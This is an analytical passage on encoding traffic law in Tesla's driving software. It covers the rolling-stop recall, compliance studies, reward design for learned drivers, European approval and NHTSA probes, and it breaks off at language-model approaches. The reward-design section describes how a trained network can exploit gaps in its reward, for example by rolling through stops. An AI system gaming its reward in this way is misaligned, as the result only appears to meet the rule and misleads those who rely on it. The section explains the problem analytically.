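Engineers can also write a driving custom into a planner on purpose, even one that breaks the law. Tesla did this with the rolling stop, in which a driver passes a stop sign slowly without coming to a standstill. On 20 October 2020, it released the feature to the small group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta on public roads. At certain all-way stops, the car slowed down and carried on at up to 5.6 mph if the junction seemed clear. Tesla disabled the feature in early 2022 through a recall of 53,822 vehicles.

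Some press reports date the feature to 2021. The Next Web wrote that Tesla had introduced it "last October". The confusion probably arose because Tesla added driving profiles in October 2021. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021) describes three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, which changed how the car handled rolling stops, lane changes, following distance and yellow lights. InsideEVs reported that Average and Assertive both allowed rolling stops, but Claims Journal mentions only Assertive.

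### The seven conditions

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the defect report filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that all had to hold for the car to roll through a stop sign at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. The table pairs each condition with the judgement a careful driver would make and with what the software still had to get right.

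| Condition | What a careful driver would consider | What the software had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has enabled the feature in the FSD Beta profile settings | Whether to break the law at all | Nothing, but one choice covered every later stop sign |
| The junction is an all-way stop | Cross traffic also has to stop | That every approach has a stop sign |
| The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | Whether the car could still stop if someone appeared | Only its own speed |
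| No relevant moving cars detected near the junction | Whether anyone else is coming | Which cars are there, which are moving and which matter |
| No relevant pedestrians or cyclists detected near the junction | Whether anyone might cross | The same, for people who are smaller and easier to hide |
| Sufficient visibility on the approach | Whether the driver can see far enough along the other roads | How much of the scene it cannot see |
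| A speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction | How fast a car that ignored its stop sign might arrive | The posted limits, but not the speed of any particular car |

The feature's conditions were stricter than the habit it copied. Many drivers roll through two-way stops, where cross traffic does not have to stop, and few of them check the speed limit on the other road first. The feature also stopped the car by default, so the car made the legal stop whenever the software registered uncertainty.

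The feature's weakness was that its conditions on cars, pedestrians and cyclists required only that the software had detected none. If the cameras missed a cyclist, those conditions were still met. The visibility condition helped when a hedge or parked van blocked the view, but not when the software overlooked someone in plain sight.

The word "relevant" is also vague, and Tesla did not define it in the defect report or on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. The software needs some filter of this kind, because a pedestrian walking away from the junction should not hold up the car. But Krisher reported for the Associated Press that Koopman, a safety researcher, raised the case of a child whom the software judges not to be relevant.

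A smaller problem is that the word "moving," taken literally, excludes a car that has already stopped on another approach and is about to go. Its driver arrived first and would expect the Tesla to wait. Tesla may have handled this case elsewhere in its software, but the published conditions do not cover it.

### Stopping from 5.6 mph

A car travelling at 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) covers 1.25 metres during a response time of half a second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 0.8 metres, so it stops in about 2 metres, less than half its own length. If the software detects a pedestrian 3 metres ahead, the car can avoid a collision.

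Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that the car slowed to about 2 mph. From that speed it would stop in about 55 centimetres. According to the defect report, the feature allowed nearly three times that speed, and Tesla did not publish how fast its cars usually rolled through stop signs.

The 2-metre figure applies only if the road is dry and the software has seen the pedestrian. On ice, where a car might brake at only 1 m/s², it would need about 4.4 metres. If the software misses the pedestrian and the human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs about 4.5 metres even on a dry road. FSD Beta was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to provide this backup, even though many owners did not know the car could roll through stop signs.

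Rolling through a stop slightly shortens the time a car spends in the path of cross traffic. Suppose a junction is 20 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes 5 seconds to clear the junction from rest and 3.9 seconds if it enters at 2.5 m/s. But the software has less time to observe the junction before the car enters, and a pedestrian at the kerb loses the clearest sign that the car has detected them.

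*Evaluating Driver Braking and Stopping Behavior at Rural Intersections* (2018) counts a minimum speed of up to 0.5 mph as a complete stop, up to 5 mph as a rolling stop, and anything faster as no stop. At the top of the speed range Tesla's feature allowed, a car would be classified as not stopping. It would also be moving at 25 times the maximum speed at which the German stop-sign formula treats a car as stopped.

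### How often people roll, and how risky it is

Most drivers do not stop completely at stop signs unless they have to. In a study of drivers in Nebraska and Iowa, *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), 1,140 of 3,004 recorded approaches ended in a full stop. About half were rolling stops, and in the rest the driver did not stop at all. The study counted a stop as full only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than most state laws. AZ Bike Law's *Stop Sign Compliance* collects older studies of drivers with no traffic to wait for, in which 1% to 24% stopped fully. It also cites a 1997 count at all-way stops in Gwinnett County, Georgia, where 7.4% of drivers stopped completely.

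It is harder to establish how dangerous this is. The largest observational study among these, the Federal Highway Administration's *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (1989), is old, but it recorded both what drivers did and what followed. Observers spent 528 hours at 142 sites and noted whether each of 31,212 vehicles stopped and whether it caused a conflict with another vehicle or a pedestrian. Adding up the published counts gives these rates:

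| What the driver did | Vehicles | Caused a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Did not stop completely | 21,110 | 407 (1.9%) |
| Stopped with no cross traffic to wait for | 1,866 | 28 (1.5%) |
| Stopped because of cross traffic | 8,236 | 299 (3.6%) |

The study's text gives the conflict rate among violators as 1.3%, but that figure is violators' conflicts as a share of all vehicles. Drivers who did not stop caused conflicts slightly more often than those who stopped at an empty junction, though the difference could be chance. Drivers who stopped for traffic and then pulled out had the highest rate, presumably because there was more traffic around them.

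Drivers choose when to roll, and they do it more when the road looks clear, so these figures do not show that stopping is pointless. The same study compared 75 intersections by their accident records over three years. At those with no accidents, 73% of drivers failed to stop, against 47% at those with 7 to 13 accidents. The accident-free sites also had about an eighth as much traffic on the approach, which probably explains both the lack of accidents and the higher share of drivers who failed to stop.

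One kind of rolling stop was more common at sites with more accidents. Some drivers waited in a queue and then followed the car ahead through without stopping at the line. They made up 4% of vehicles at the accident-free sites and 26% at the worst ones. Tesla's condition about moving cars would normally have ruled this out, since the car in front would have just set off.

Crash records are also hard to interpret. *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities* (Retting, Weinstein and Solomon, 2004) gives a figure of nearly 700,000 police-reported crashes a year at American stop signs, about a third of them with injuries. Stop-sign violations accounted for about 70% of the crashes studied. That percentage does not measure rolling stops, because a driver can also violate a stop sign by stopping and then pulling out in front of someone. A study of rural crashes by Stokes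 and colleagues, quoted by AZ Bike Law, found that most involved drivers who entered the main road after misjudging or failing to see the traffic on it.

*Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022), from Iowa State University's transport institute (InTrans), comes closer to the question. The study used recordings from volunteers' cars and found 38 crashes, near-crashes and similar events at rural intersections. Drivers in these events were more likely to have failed to stop. But the study separated "rolling stop" from "no stop", and for most comparisons it grouped rolling stops with full stops. The result is therefore evidence against driving past a stop sign at speed, but much weaker evidence against slowing to walking pace.

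None of these studies isolates slow rolls through empty all-way stops with a clear view, the only rolling stops Tesla's feature was meant to perform. The evidence suggests that the extra risk is small if the driver judges the junction correctly. For a planner, the main question is therefore how accurate its perception is.

### What "no known crashes" proves

Tesla said in the defect report that it knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports related to the feature. This is weak evidence of safety because only a few thousand cars ran the feature for most of its 15 months. According to Claims Journal, Tesla said in January 2022 that nearly 60,000 American vehicles had FSD Beta, up from a few thousand at the end of September.

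If those cars rolled through a million stop signs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about three per million. For comparison, if America's roughly 230 million drivers each pass four stop signs a day, 700,000 crashes a year is about two per million. So that record could not show that the feature was as safe as ordinary driving, and human supervisors may have prevented some crashes by braking.

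### The argument over the recall

The feature attracted attention on social media, and NHTSA began asking Tesla about it. The agency and the company met on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided on what it called a voluntary recall. It would disable the feature starting with an over-the-air software update, which it expected to begin sending in early February. Owners only had to install the update.

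Musk said "there were no safety issues" because the car went ahead only when it had a clear view and there were no cars or pedestrians. But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, stated that the company had decided that a safety defect existed. Federal rules require that wording, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla believed.

NHTSA said that entering a junction without stopping can increase the risk of a crash. It added that the law against selling vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". A planner that encodes an unsafe driving custom can therefore be defective even when it works as designed. A defect is usually something that has gone wrong, as when Waymo's cars drove past school buses after a software change. Tesla's feature worked as its engineers intended, so the defect was present in all 53,822 vehicles.

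Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, argues that the agency was wrong. Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, makes several points in the article and the discussion below it:

- Rolling through a deserted junction is safe. Many countries with better safety records than the United States rarely use stop signs and rely on yield signs or roundabouts, where drivers do not have to stop if the way is clear.
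- NHTSA has never objected to a car that can do 100 mph, or to a cruise control that a driver can set to that speed. An ordinary car will go straight through a stop sign unless the driver brakes.
- FSD Beta did many things by mistake that were far more dangerous than a rolling stop.
- At the speeds involved, the car could stop in 1.1 feet.

The last figure is too low for the top of Tesla's range. To stop from 5.6 mph in 1.1 feet (34 centimetres), a car would have to brake at more than 9 m/s² with no delay, which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. But 2 metres is still a short distance, so the correction doesn't change the main point.

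The comparison with yield signs is stronger, since Tesla's conditions in effect turn a stop sign into a yield sign. Koopman made the same observation as a criticism. But other road users expect different things at the two signs. A pedestrian at a yield sign knows that a car may keep rolling, while one at an all-way stop is entitled to expect it to halt. If American stop signs are unnecessary at some junctions, a city can replace them with yield signs, which everybody there will see.

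Whether the feature is comparable to cruise control depends on who decides to break the law. A driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph has chosen that speed and can see it on the display. Koopman, in a passage that a reader quoted to Templeton, objected that Tesla's software decided to break the law on the driver's behalf, without approval each time, and that drivers learned the exact conditions for a rolling stop only from the recall. Drivers would still have been responsible if the car had hit a child. Templeton conceded that many users had not known their cars could roll through stops.

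The best argument for the recall seems to be that any ticket would go to the driver, although Tesla had chosen the speed, the conditions and which traffic counted as "relevant". California's safety exception would not have helped Tesla, even if it had applied to a Level 2 system, because a rolling stop mainly saves time.

### One driver's habit and a fleet's

Supporters of rolling stops say that the car was only doing what nearly everyone does. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* found clear evidence of "California rolls" among drivers in Los Angeles, and proposes using such data to make automated cars behave more like people, for example to avoid rear-end crashes. A driver who expects the car in front to roll may hit it when it stops. Rear-end collisions made up about 12% of the crashes that Retting and colleagues examined, and were the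 most common kind that did not involve a stop-sign violation.

The objection is that a company copies any error in the feature's judgement into every car. People judge each rolling stop separately, so one mistake affects one junction, whereas cars with the same software share the same blind spots. If each recalled car had rolled through one stop sign a day, the total would have been nearly 20 million rolls a year, and an error that occurs once in a million rolls would have occurred about 20 times. The error would also recur wherever the same conditions did, such as at a school crossing where low sun hides children every winter morning. Ticketing one car would not have changed how the others drove, as Austin found when it cited Waymo for school-bus violations.

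The uniformity can also be an advantage, though. InTrans reports that drivers who look away from the road several times are more likely not to stop. Tesla's software would never have rolled through at 10 mph because of hurry or distraction, and NHTSA could remove the behaviour from the whole fleet with one recall, which nobody can do with human drivers. If a developer could show that its cars detected pedestrians at junctions much more reliably than people do, their rolling stops might be safer than human ones. Tesla published no such evidence, and it is reasonable to expect a company that wants to break the law to provide it.

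Complying with the law also had drawbacks. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one Tesla user complained that full stops made the driving feel less natural. Another was using FSD Beta less because the car now sat at stop signs for so long that it held up traffic. A third often took over at busy junctions because the car hesitated. These are a few opinions from people who liked the old behaviour, but they show the problem Tesla faced next, which was that a legal stop can still last too long for the drivers behind.

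### The recall of February 2023

A year later, Tesla recalled every vehicle with FSD Beta, 362,758 in all. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company said that in rare circumstances the system could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. It listed four situations:

- driving through certain junctions on a stale yellow, meaning a yellow light that is about to turn red
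- the "perceived duration" of the car's standstill at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there
- adjusting speed in zones where the limit changes, given the signs detected and the margin over the limit that the driver had set
- moving out of certain turn-only lanes to carry on straight ahead

The reference to customs is unusual in a defect report. In 2022 Tesla had removed the rolling stop, a common custom, because it was illegal. Here it treated breaching a custom as a possible safety risk in itself. The wording is reasonable because driving that surprises other people can cause crashes even when it is legal. But nobody publishes local customs, and Tesla did not identify any that its cars had breached.

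The stop-sign item is particularly vague, because a "perceived duration" could be too short for the law or too long for the drivers behind. NHTSA was more direct, listing "failing to come to a complete stop at stop signs" among the unsafe actions, according to PBS. If that is accurate, some cars were still not stopping properly a year after Tesla had disabled the rolling stop. Tesla reported no cause for any of the four behaviours, so it is unclear whether this one came from a leftover rule, imprecise braking or something else.

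NHTSA had raised its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. A company can carry out a recall while denying a defect, which avoids a dispute with the agency but leaves the disputed rule unsettled for other developers.

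According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the planner now handles yellow lights by weighing estimates of how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would take to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red. These are much the same quantities as in the yellow-light rule discussed earlier, but Tesla calls its method a trade-off, so it seems to work like a set of cost terms.

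At stop signs, Tesla changed how the car slows down on the approach to make the manoeuvre feel "more perceptible and natural". The notes do not cover how long the car stops or whether it had been failing to stop completely. In turn-only lanes, the car would treat leaving the lane as a lane change and signal, which warns other drivers but does not prevent the car from leaving.

Regulators and companies treat speeding, another common violation, differently from rolling stops. Drivers could previously set FSD Beta to exceed the speed limit by a fixed number of miles per hour or by a percentage. Tesla removed the fixed option, which makes sense because 10 mph over the limit is 15% too fast on a 65 mph road but 67% too fast in a 15 mph zone. It kept the percentage option, so the car could still speed on purpose. It also added a glow behind the speed-limit icon when the set speed is more than 50%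 above the limit. Unlike with the rolling stop, the driver picks the margin and can see it, which is close to the distinction Koopman had drawn.

NHTSA has since opened an investigation into traffic violations under FSD, including cars going straight from turn-only lanes, which is similar to the behaviour that the 2023 remedy addressed. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla to list every warning the system gives when it takes an action that may violate a traffic law, and to state how long after detection the driver receives it.

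## Teaching a traffic rule to a learned driver

In 2022 Tesla removed the rolling stop from Full Self-Driving (FSD) by disabling one feature. Version 12, which Elon Musk demonstrated in August 2023 on a livestreamed drive through Palo Alto in a Model S, had hardly any features that could be disabled this way. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's statement that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Its neural network had learned to drive from videos recorded by Tesla's cars.

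At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. The recall had removed this habit, but it had returned without anyone programming it. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. The older studies of stop signs all found higher rates, so Tesla may have used a stricter definition of stopping. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted, but judging by that drive, the training had not fully worked.

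### Where the rule goes

In a hand-written planner, an engineer who wants the car to stop fully at stop signs finds the condition that lets it roll through, deletes it and tests the result. In a neural network, the same behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, which also affect how the car treats yield signs, crossings and queues. Engineers change it by changing the training, and the new network may drive differently in places that have nothing to do with stop signs, so they have to retest much more than the behaviour they meant to fix.

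Engineers must still define a traffic rule to teach it to a learned driver. Whether they select examples of full stops or write a reward for stopping, they must decide how slow counts as stopped. They use this definition in training, where it influences the driver, but the car no longer uses it to check each trajectory.

### Choosing the examples

Suppose 0.5% of the stop-sign approaches in a company's driving recordings end in a full stop. A network that copied these drivers would stop fully about once in 200 approaches. Engineers can correct this by giving the full stops more weight in training. For full stops to make up half of the weighted total, each one must count 199 times as much as a rolling stop. To reach 99%, each must count about 19,700 times as much.

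With weights that large, the network's behaviour at stop signs depends on only 5,000 recordings, including any bad habits the drivers show in them. Deleting the rolling stops altogether has the same problem, because it leaves the same 5,000 recordings.

These recordings are also a biased sample. In the Federal Highway Administration's roadside counts, about 80% of the drivers who stopped completely did so because of cross traffic. A network trained mainly on such examples could learn to stop for crossing cars but still roll through empty junctions, where the sign is the only reason to stop. Engineers have to pick out the full stops at empty junctions and weight them separately.

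Moderate weights can fail in another way. If the car waits at the line in half the weighted examples and crosses it at 2 m/s in the other half, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will cross at 1 m/s, which is still illegal and which none of the drivers did. Networks that predict several possible trajectories with a probability for each can avoid this, though the car must then choose the right one.

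A company can also pay people to drive and record the examples it lacks. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for approval in Europe, describes trained operators who drive by hand to collect high-quality recordings for the network. They had driven 1,953,566 miles in Europe, including 201,507 in Germany. Such drivers can follow local law exactly even where customers do not. But they cover only the places where the company sends them, and rare situations remain rare in their recordings.

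### Rewards

Imitation learning can only teach driving that someone has demonstrated. Reinforcement learning can teach other driving too, because the network varies its own driving and training reinforces the variations that earn more reward. Engineers add a rule as a term in the reward, for example by subtracting 10 points when the car crosses a stop line without stopping first.

Training can reinforce correct behavior only if the network sometimes produces it. If the network stops fully once in 200 approaches, 10,000 simulated approaches supply about 50 full stops to reward. If it never stops fully, engineers can start from a network that has already learned by imitation, or give partial credit for slowing down.

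Giving partial credit for slowing down can teach the network not to stop. If crossing at walking pace loses one point and the time spent on a full stop loses 1.5, the network scores higher by rolling through, and further training will make it do so more consistently.

The network can exploit any gap in the formula. The German stop-sign formula, for example, is satisfied by a standstill at any earlier stop line. If it were the reward on a long simulated drive, a car could learn to stop properly at the first sign and roll through the rest. The car could also learn to wait three seconds at every deserted junction, because the formula requires a three-second stop.

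A reward works like a cost term that applies only during training. In simulation, the scoring software has the exact position of every line and the colour of every light. On the road, the car relies only on its sensors, and unless engineers add a separate check, no software calculates the penalty before the car moves. Training can make violations rare, but it cannot rule them out in a scene the network misreads.

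### Training against a rule-based score

Engineers often combine several rules into one score. A common choice in research comes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded driving. The network receives sensor data from a scene and outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds. Software simulates the car along that trajectory while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, then calculates:

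```
score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12
```

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits another road user.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.
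- **TTC** (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a minimum time away from a crash and 0 otherwise.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and turning stay within set limits.

The first version of the score does not account for traffic lights. The second version multiplies the score by two more terms, one for red lights and one for driving in the correct direction. It also adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average, each with a weight of 2, so the divisor becomes 16.

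Engineers can use the score as a reward. Alternatively, they can use software to score thousands of candidate trajectories for each recorded scene in advance, then train the network to predict those scores from the sensor data. On the road, the car follows the candidate with the best predicted score.

The red-light term multiplies all the others, so no amount of progress can make up for running a red light. But the network chooses under uncertainty, and its prediction averages over the possible states of the scene.

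Suppose a network has to decide whether to drive on when a light may be red. If the light is green, driving on scores 1 and waiting scores 11/16, or about 0.69, because the car makes no progress. If it is red, driving on scores 0 and waiting scores 1, since the reference planner would wait too. A network that maximises its expected score will drive on whenever it estimates the chance of red at below about 24%. Most people would want the car to wait at a much lower chance of red. Engineers can lower the threshold by scoring a violation below zero, but they then have to choose how far below, as with any other penalty.

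Both versions omit stop signs and speed limits, so a network could earn a perfect score while speeding and rolling through every stop sign. Even if they included stop signs, a four-second window is too short for a car to approach a line, stop for three seconds and move off. Because the other road users never react, the score also cannot show whether another driver would have yielded to the car or braked hard for it.

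The second version waives a rule if the human driver broke it in the same recording. This keeps map errors from counting as violations and excuses a car that crosses a line to pass a stopped truck. It also excuses running a red light if the recorded driver ran it, so the standard again depends partly on what people do.

### Tesla's case for an exemption

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and NHTSA investigates afterwards. European authorities approve a system before customers can use it. UN Regulation 171, the relevant standard for FSD, covers systems that help a driver who stays in charge. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that when a new technology does not fit the rules, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption by showing at least an equivalent level of safety.

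Tesla based its application partly on the nature of learned driving. It describes the trajectory as the result of a "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it considers incompatible with traditional deterministic regulations. It says that traffic rules, safe distances and smooth driving emerge from imitating good human drivers. It asked for five exemptions:

1. On highways, the car may start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually.
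2. The same applies on all other roads.
3. The car may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver about inattention.
4. The car may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. In certain cases, the car may exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match surrounding traffic.

The appeal to probability does little to justify these requests. A limit on cornering or speed applies to the car's output, however the software arrived at it, and a safety filter can enforce such a limit on a neural network. Tesla argues more persuasively that the regulation's limits keep the system from taking safe actions it has learned. A car that may not corner hard could indeed be unable to avoid an obstacle. Traficom also accepts that some exemptions arise because the law assumes separate assistance functions, whereas FSD is a single system.

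The application includes results from 611 drives on fixed routes in six European cities, with a safety driver on board. Software counted each encounter with a traffic light, crossing or other feature as a test, and the car failed if the safety driver had to intervene.

| Feature | Tests | Interventions | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| School zone | 652 | 3 | 99.5% |
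| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Lane reserved for buses | 1,329 | 95 | 92.8% |

Stop signs and bus lanes had the worst results. With both, the legal action can differ from the one that seems natural in the surrounding traffic. Drivers had to intervene at about one stop sign in 14, two years after Tesla began training its network to stop. Tesla does not break the failures down, so some may have been cars that hesitated too long. Daytime pass rates at stop signs ranged from 88% to nearly 99% across groups of results that seem to correspond to cities.

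Tesla emphasises that more than 99% of tests passed and that none of the failures was safety-critical. But each drive contained about 380 tests, so unless Tesla counted the same intervention under several headings, safety drivers stepped in nearly four times per drive of about an hour. Tesla designed the routes to be difficult, so ordinary drives would probably need fewer interventions. The pass rate also depends on the safety driver's judgement, because a car that rolls through a stop at 1 mph passes if the driver doesn't intervene.

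Cars using FSD covered 993,940 miles in Europe without causing a collision, but Tesla's operators also drove nearly two million miles by hand without causing one, so these tests cannot show which is safer. Tesla claims, based on driving by customers in North America, that FSD has 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that this comparison does not control for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, all of which may affect when people switch the system on.

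### The 708 samples

For the fifth request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments from its European test fleet. In each, the car was travelling faster than the limit it had detected, the software had raised its maximum speed above that limit, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind in the same direction. Tesla excluded cases in which the car's speed or the median traffic speed was below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of them, the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

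This is reasonable evidence that the function seldom makes a car drive faster than the traffic around it. The 98% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car stuck behind another vehicle cannot go faster than that vehicle for long. The test also required only one other vehicle, and with one vehicle the median and fastest speeds are the same.

Tesla selected only moments when the car exceeded the limit, so the samples do not show how often it does. They also leave out empty roads, where there is no traffic to match. Tesla reports how the car's speed compared with other vehicles but not how far it was above the limit, so a car driving at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone counts as a success if everyone else is also driving at 50.

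Tesla concludes that the function corrects for errors in the detected speed limit, but the analysis did not compare the detected limit with the true one, which that conclusion would require. If the limit was 50 and the software had read 30, driving at 50 was legal. If the software had read the limit correctly, the car was speeding because other drivers were. The 708 samples are consistent with both explanations, and the wording of the request covers both.

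Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, reports that a Belgian safety group found FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones the group tested, averaging 44 km/h. A car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30. The two results are compatible, because a car can speed in most of a city's slow zones and still never be the fastest vehicle there.

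### The European decision

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised), initially for the Netherlands only. Other EU member states could recognise the approval or wait for a vote on an EU-wide exemption. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of its own test runs over 18 months and a separate check of Tesla's statistics. RDW compared recent Teslas without FSD to test cars that had used it in Europe, which avoids the weakness of the North American data. It also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system installed, and RDW knew of no relevant incidents.

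The dispute among the other countries was mainly about speed and involved two functions. Contextual Max Speed, which the 708 samples concern, raises the car's maximum speed to suit the traffic. Speed Offset lets the driver allow the car to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Traficom reported that Tesla justified the offset by saying that the system sometimes misreads the limit and that a car that keeps strictly to it can disrupt traffic when nobody else does. The agency replied that the offset also enables intentional speeding and that speeding is very common in Finland. It added that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it has not trained for, such as travelling much faster than its surroundings.

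Claims Journal (2026) reports that an Estonian official shared the concern about speeding, but Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible. That reasoning fits the speed offset, which the driver sets, better than Contextual Max Speed, where the software decides when to exceed the limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, asked governments to reject both functions.

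Germany's transport ministry was then willing to accept an offset of at most 10% and wanted a new name for the system, according to *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026). In November, RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request. The maximum offset fell to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), and FSD became Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The offset now resets to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). Drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

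| Detected limit | Highest speed with a 50% offset | Highest speed with a 10% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h |

Tesla put a fixed numerical cap on what its network may do and could send the cap to cars as a software update. This weakens the claim that learned driving and deterministic rules cannot be combined.

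However, the cap only limits how far a driver can choose to exceed the speed limit the car has detected, which may be wrong. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that the Belgian group found the system often misreads speed limits. If the software reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 in favour in late November, after Italy's endorsement. The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules, which takes about two years and makes the technology available to every manufacturer.

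### The American record

RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so the record of one can't be used to judge the other. In the United States, the main evidence about traffic violations comes from PE25012, an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. By 3 December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and was still conducting a preliminary evaluation.

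In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Those cars presumably detected a reason to stop, so they are unlikely to have missed the signal altogether. The network could instead have treated some other cue as permission to go. Drivers often set off when the cars beside them do, and a network trained on their driving could learn that cue along with the light, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

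The repeated incidents in Joppa are consistent with some kind of learned error, because a network tends to repeat a mistake when it encounters the same scene. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but the cause may also exist at similar junctions elsewhere.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla could help separate the explanations. For each crash, the agency requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived, whether that was correct, what the car planned to do and what the driver saw. If the log shows that the system perceived a red light as green, perception failed, whereas if it perceived red and planned to go, the planner failed. These failures are harder to tell apart in a single network, because the light shown on the driver's screen may not be the information that determined the trajectory.

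Eighty reports are a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law. Tesla says customers drove nearly two billion miles with the system in 2025, mostly without filing anything with the government. But drivers who brake in time have little reason to complain, and publicity about an investigation brings in more complaints. NHTSA therefore also asked for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, which would let it calculate complaints per mile. Teslarati mentions a separate NHTSA investigation into FSD crashes in reduced visibility, whereas PE25012 also covers signals and signs in plain view.

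While the agency was collecting these reports, Tesla gave American drivers more aggressive driving styles to choose from but less control over speed. Version 14, released in October 2025, removed the setting for how far the car may exceed the limit, according to a column in Electrek. Drivers now pick one of five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry or Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit. The columnist wants the car to keep up with traffic that is speeding, but objects to losing the ability to set a number. A driver who allowed 10% over the limit under the old setting had chosen how far to break the law, whereas a driver who selects Hurry agrees to speed without knowing by how much. This raises the same objection as the rolling stop, that the company made the decision for the driver.

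Tesla does not offer these profiles in Europe, and they cannot explain violations by a car with no driver to select one. Petition DP26010 concerns driverless Robotaxis in school zones, both Model Ys and the two-seat Cybercab. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists only four reports and no crashes, which is enough to justify a closer look but too little to estimate a rate.

School-zone limits are hard for a network to learn from other drivers. The lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights flash, so the same street has two correct speeds, and recordings will include many drivers who ignored the lower one. Engineers can add a reward for keeping to it, but the training software then needs data on when each zone was active. In a supervised car, a person can brake if the car misses the lower limit. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla could not rely on the argument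 about driver responsibility that persuaded Estonia. As of 13 October 2026, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the petition.

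## Giving a driving model the rule in words

Engineers who teach a network a rule through training have to retrain it when the rule changes. Some research systems avoid this by giving a language model the text of the law while the car is driving. If a state amends its school-bus law, engineers replace a document. The model can also cite the passage behind a decision. Researchers have good evidence that the text improves a model's answers to questions about driving, but very little that it improves the driving.

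### Looking up the law for a scene

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, describe an early system of this kind, built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It works in four steps:

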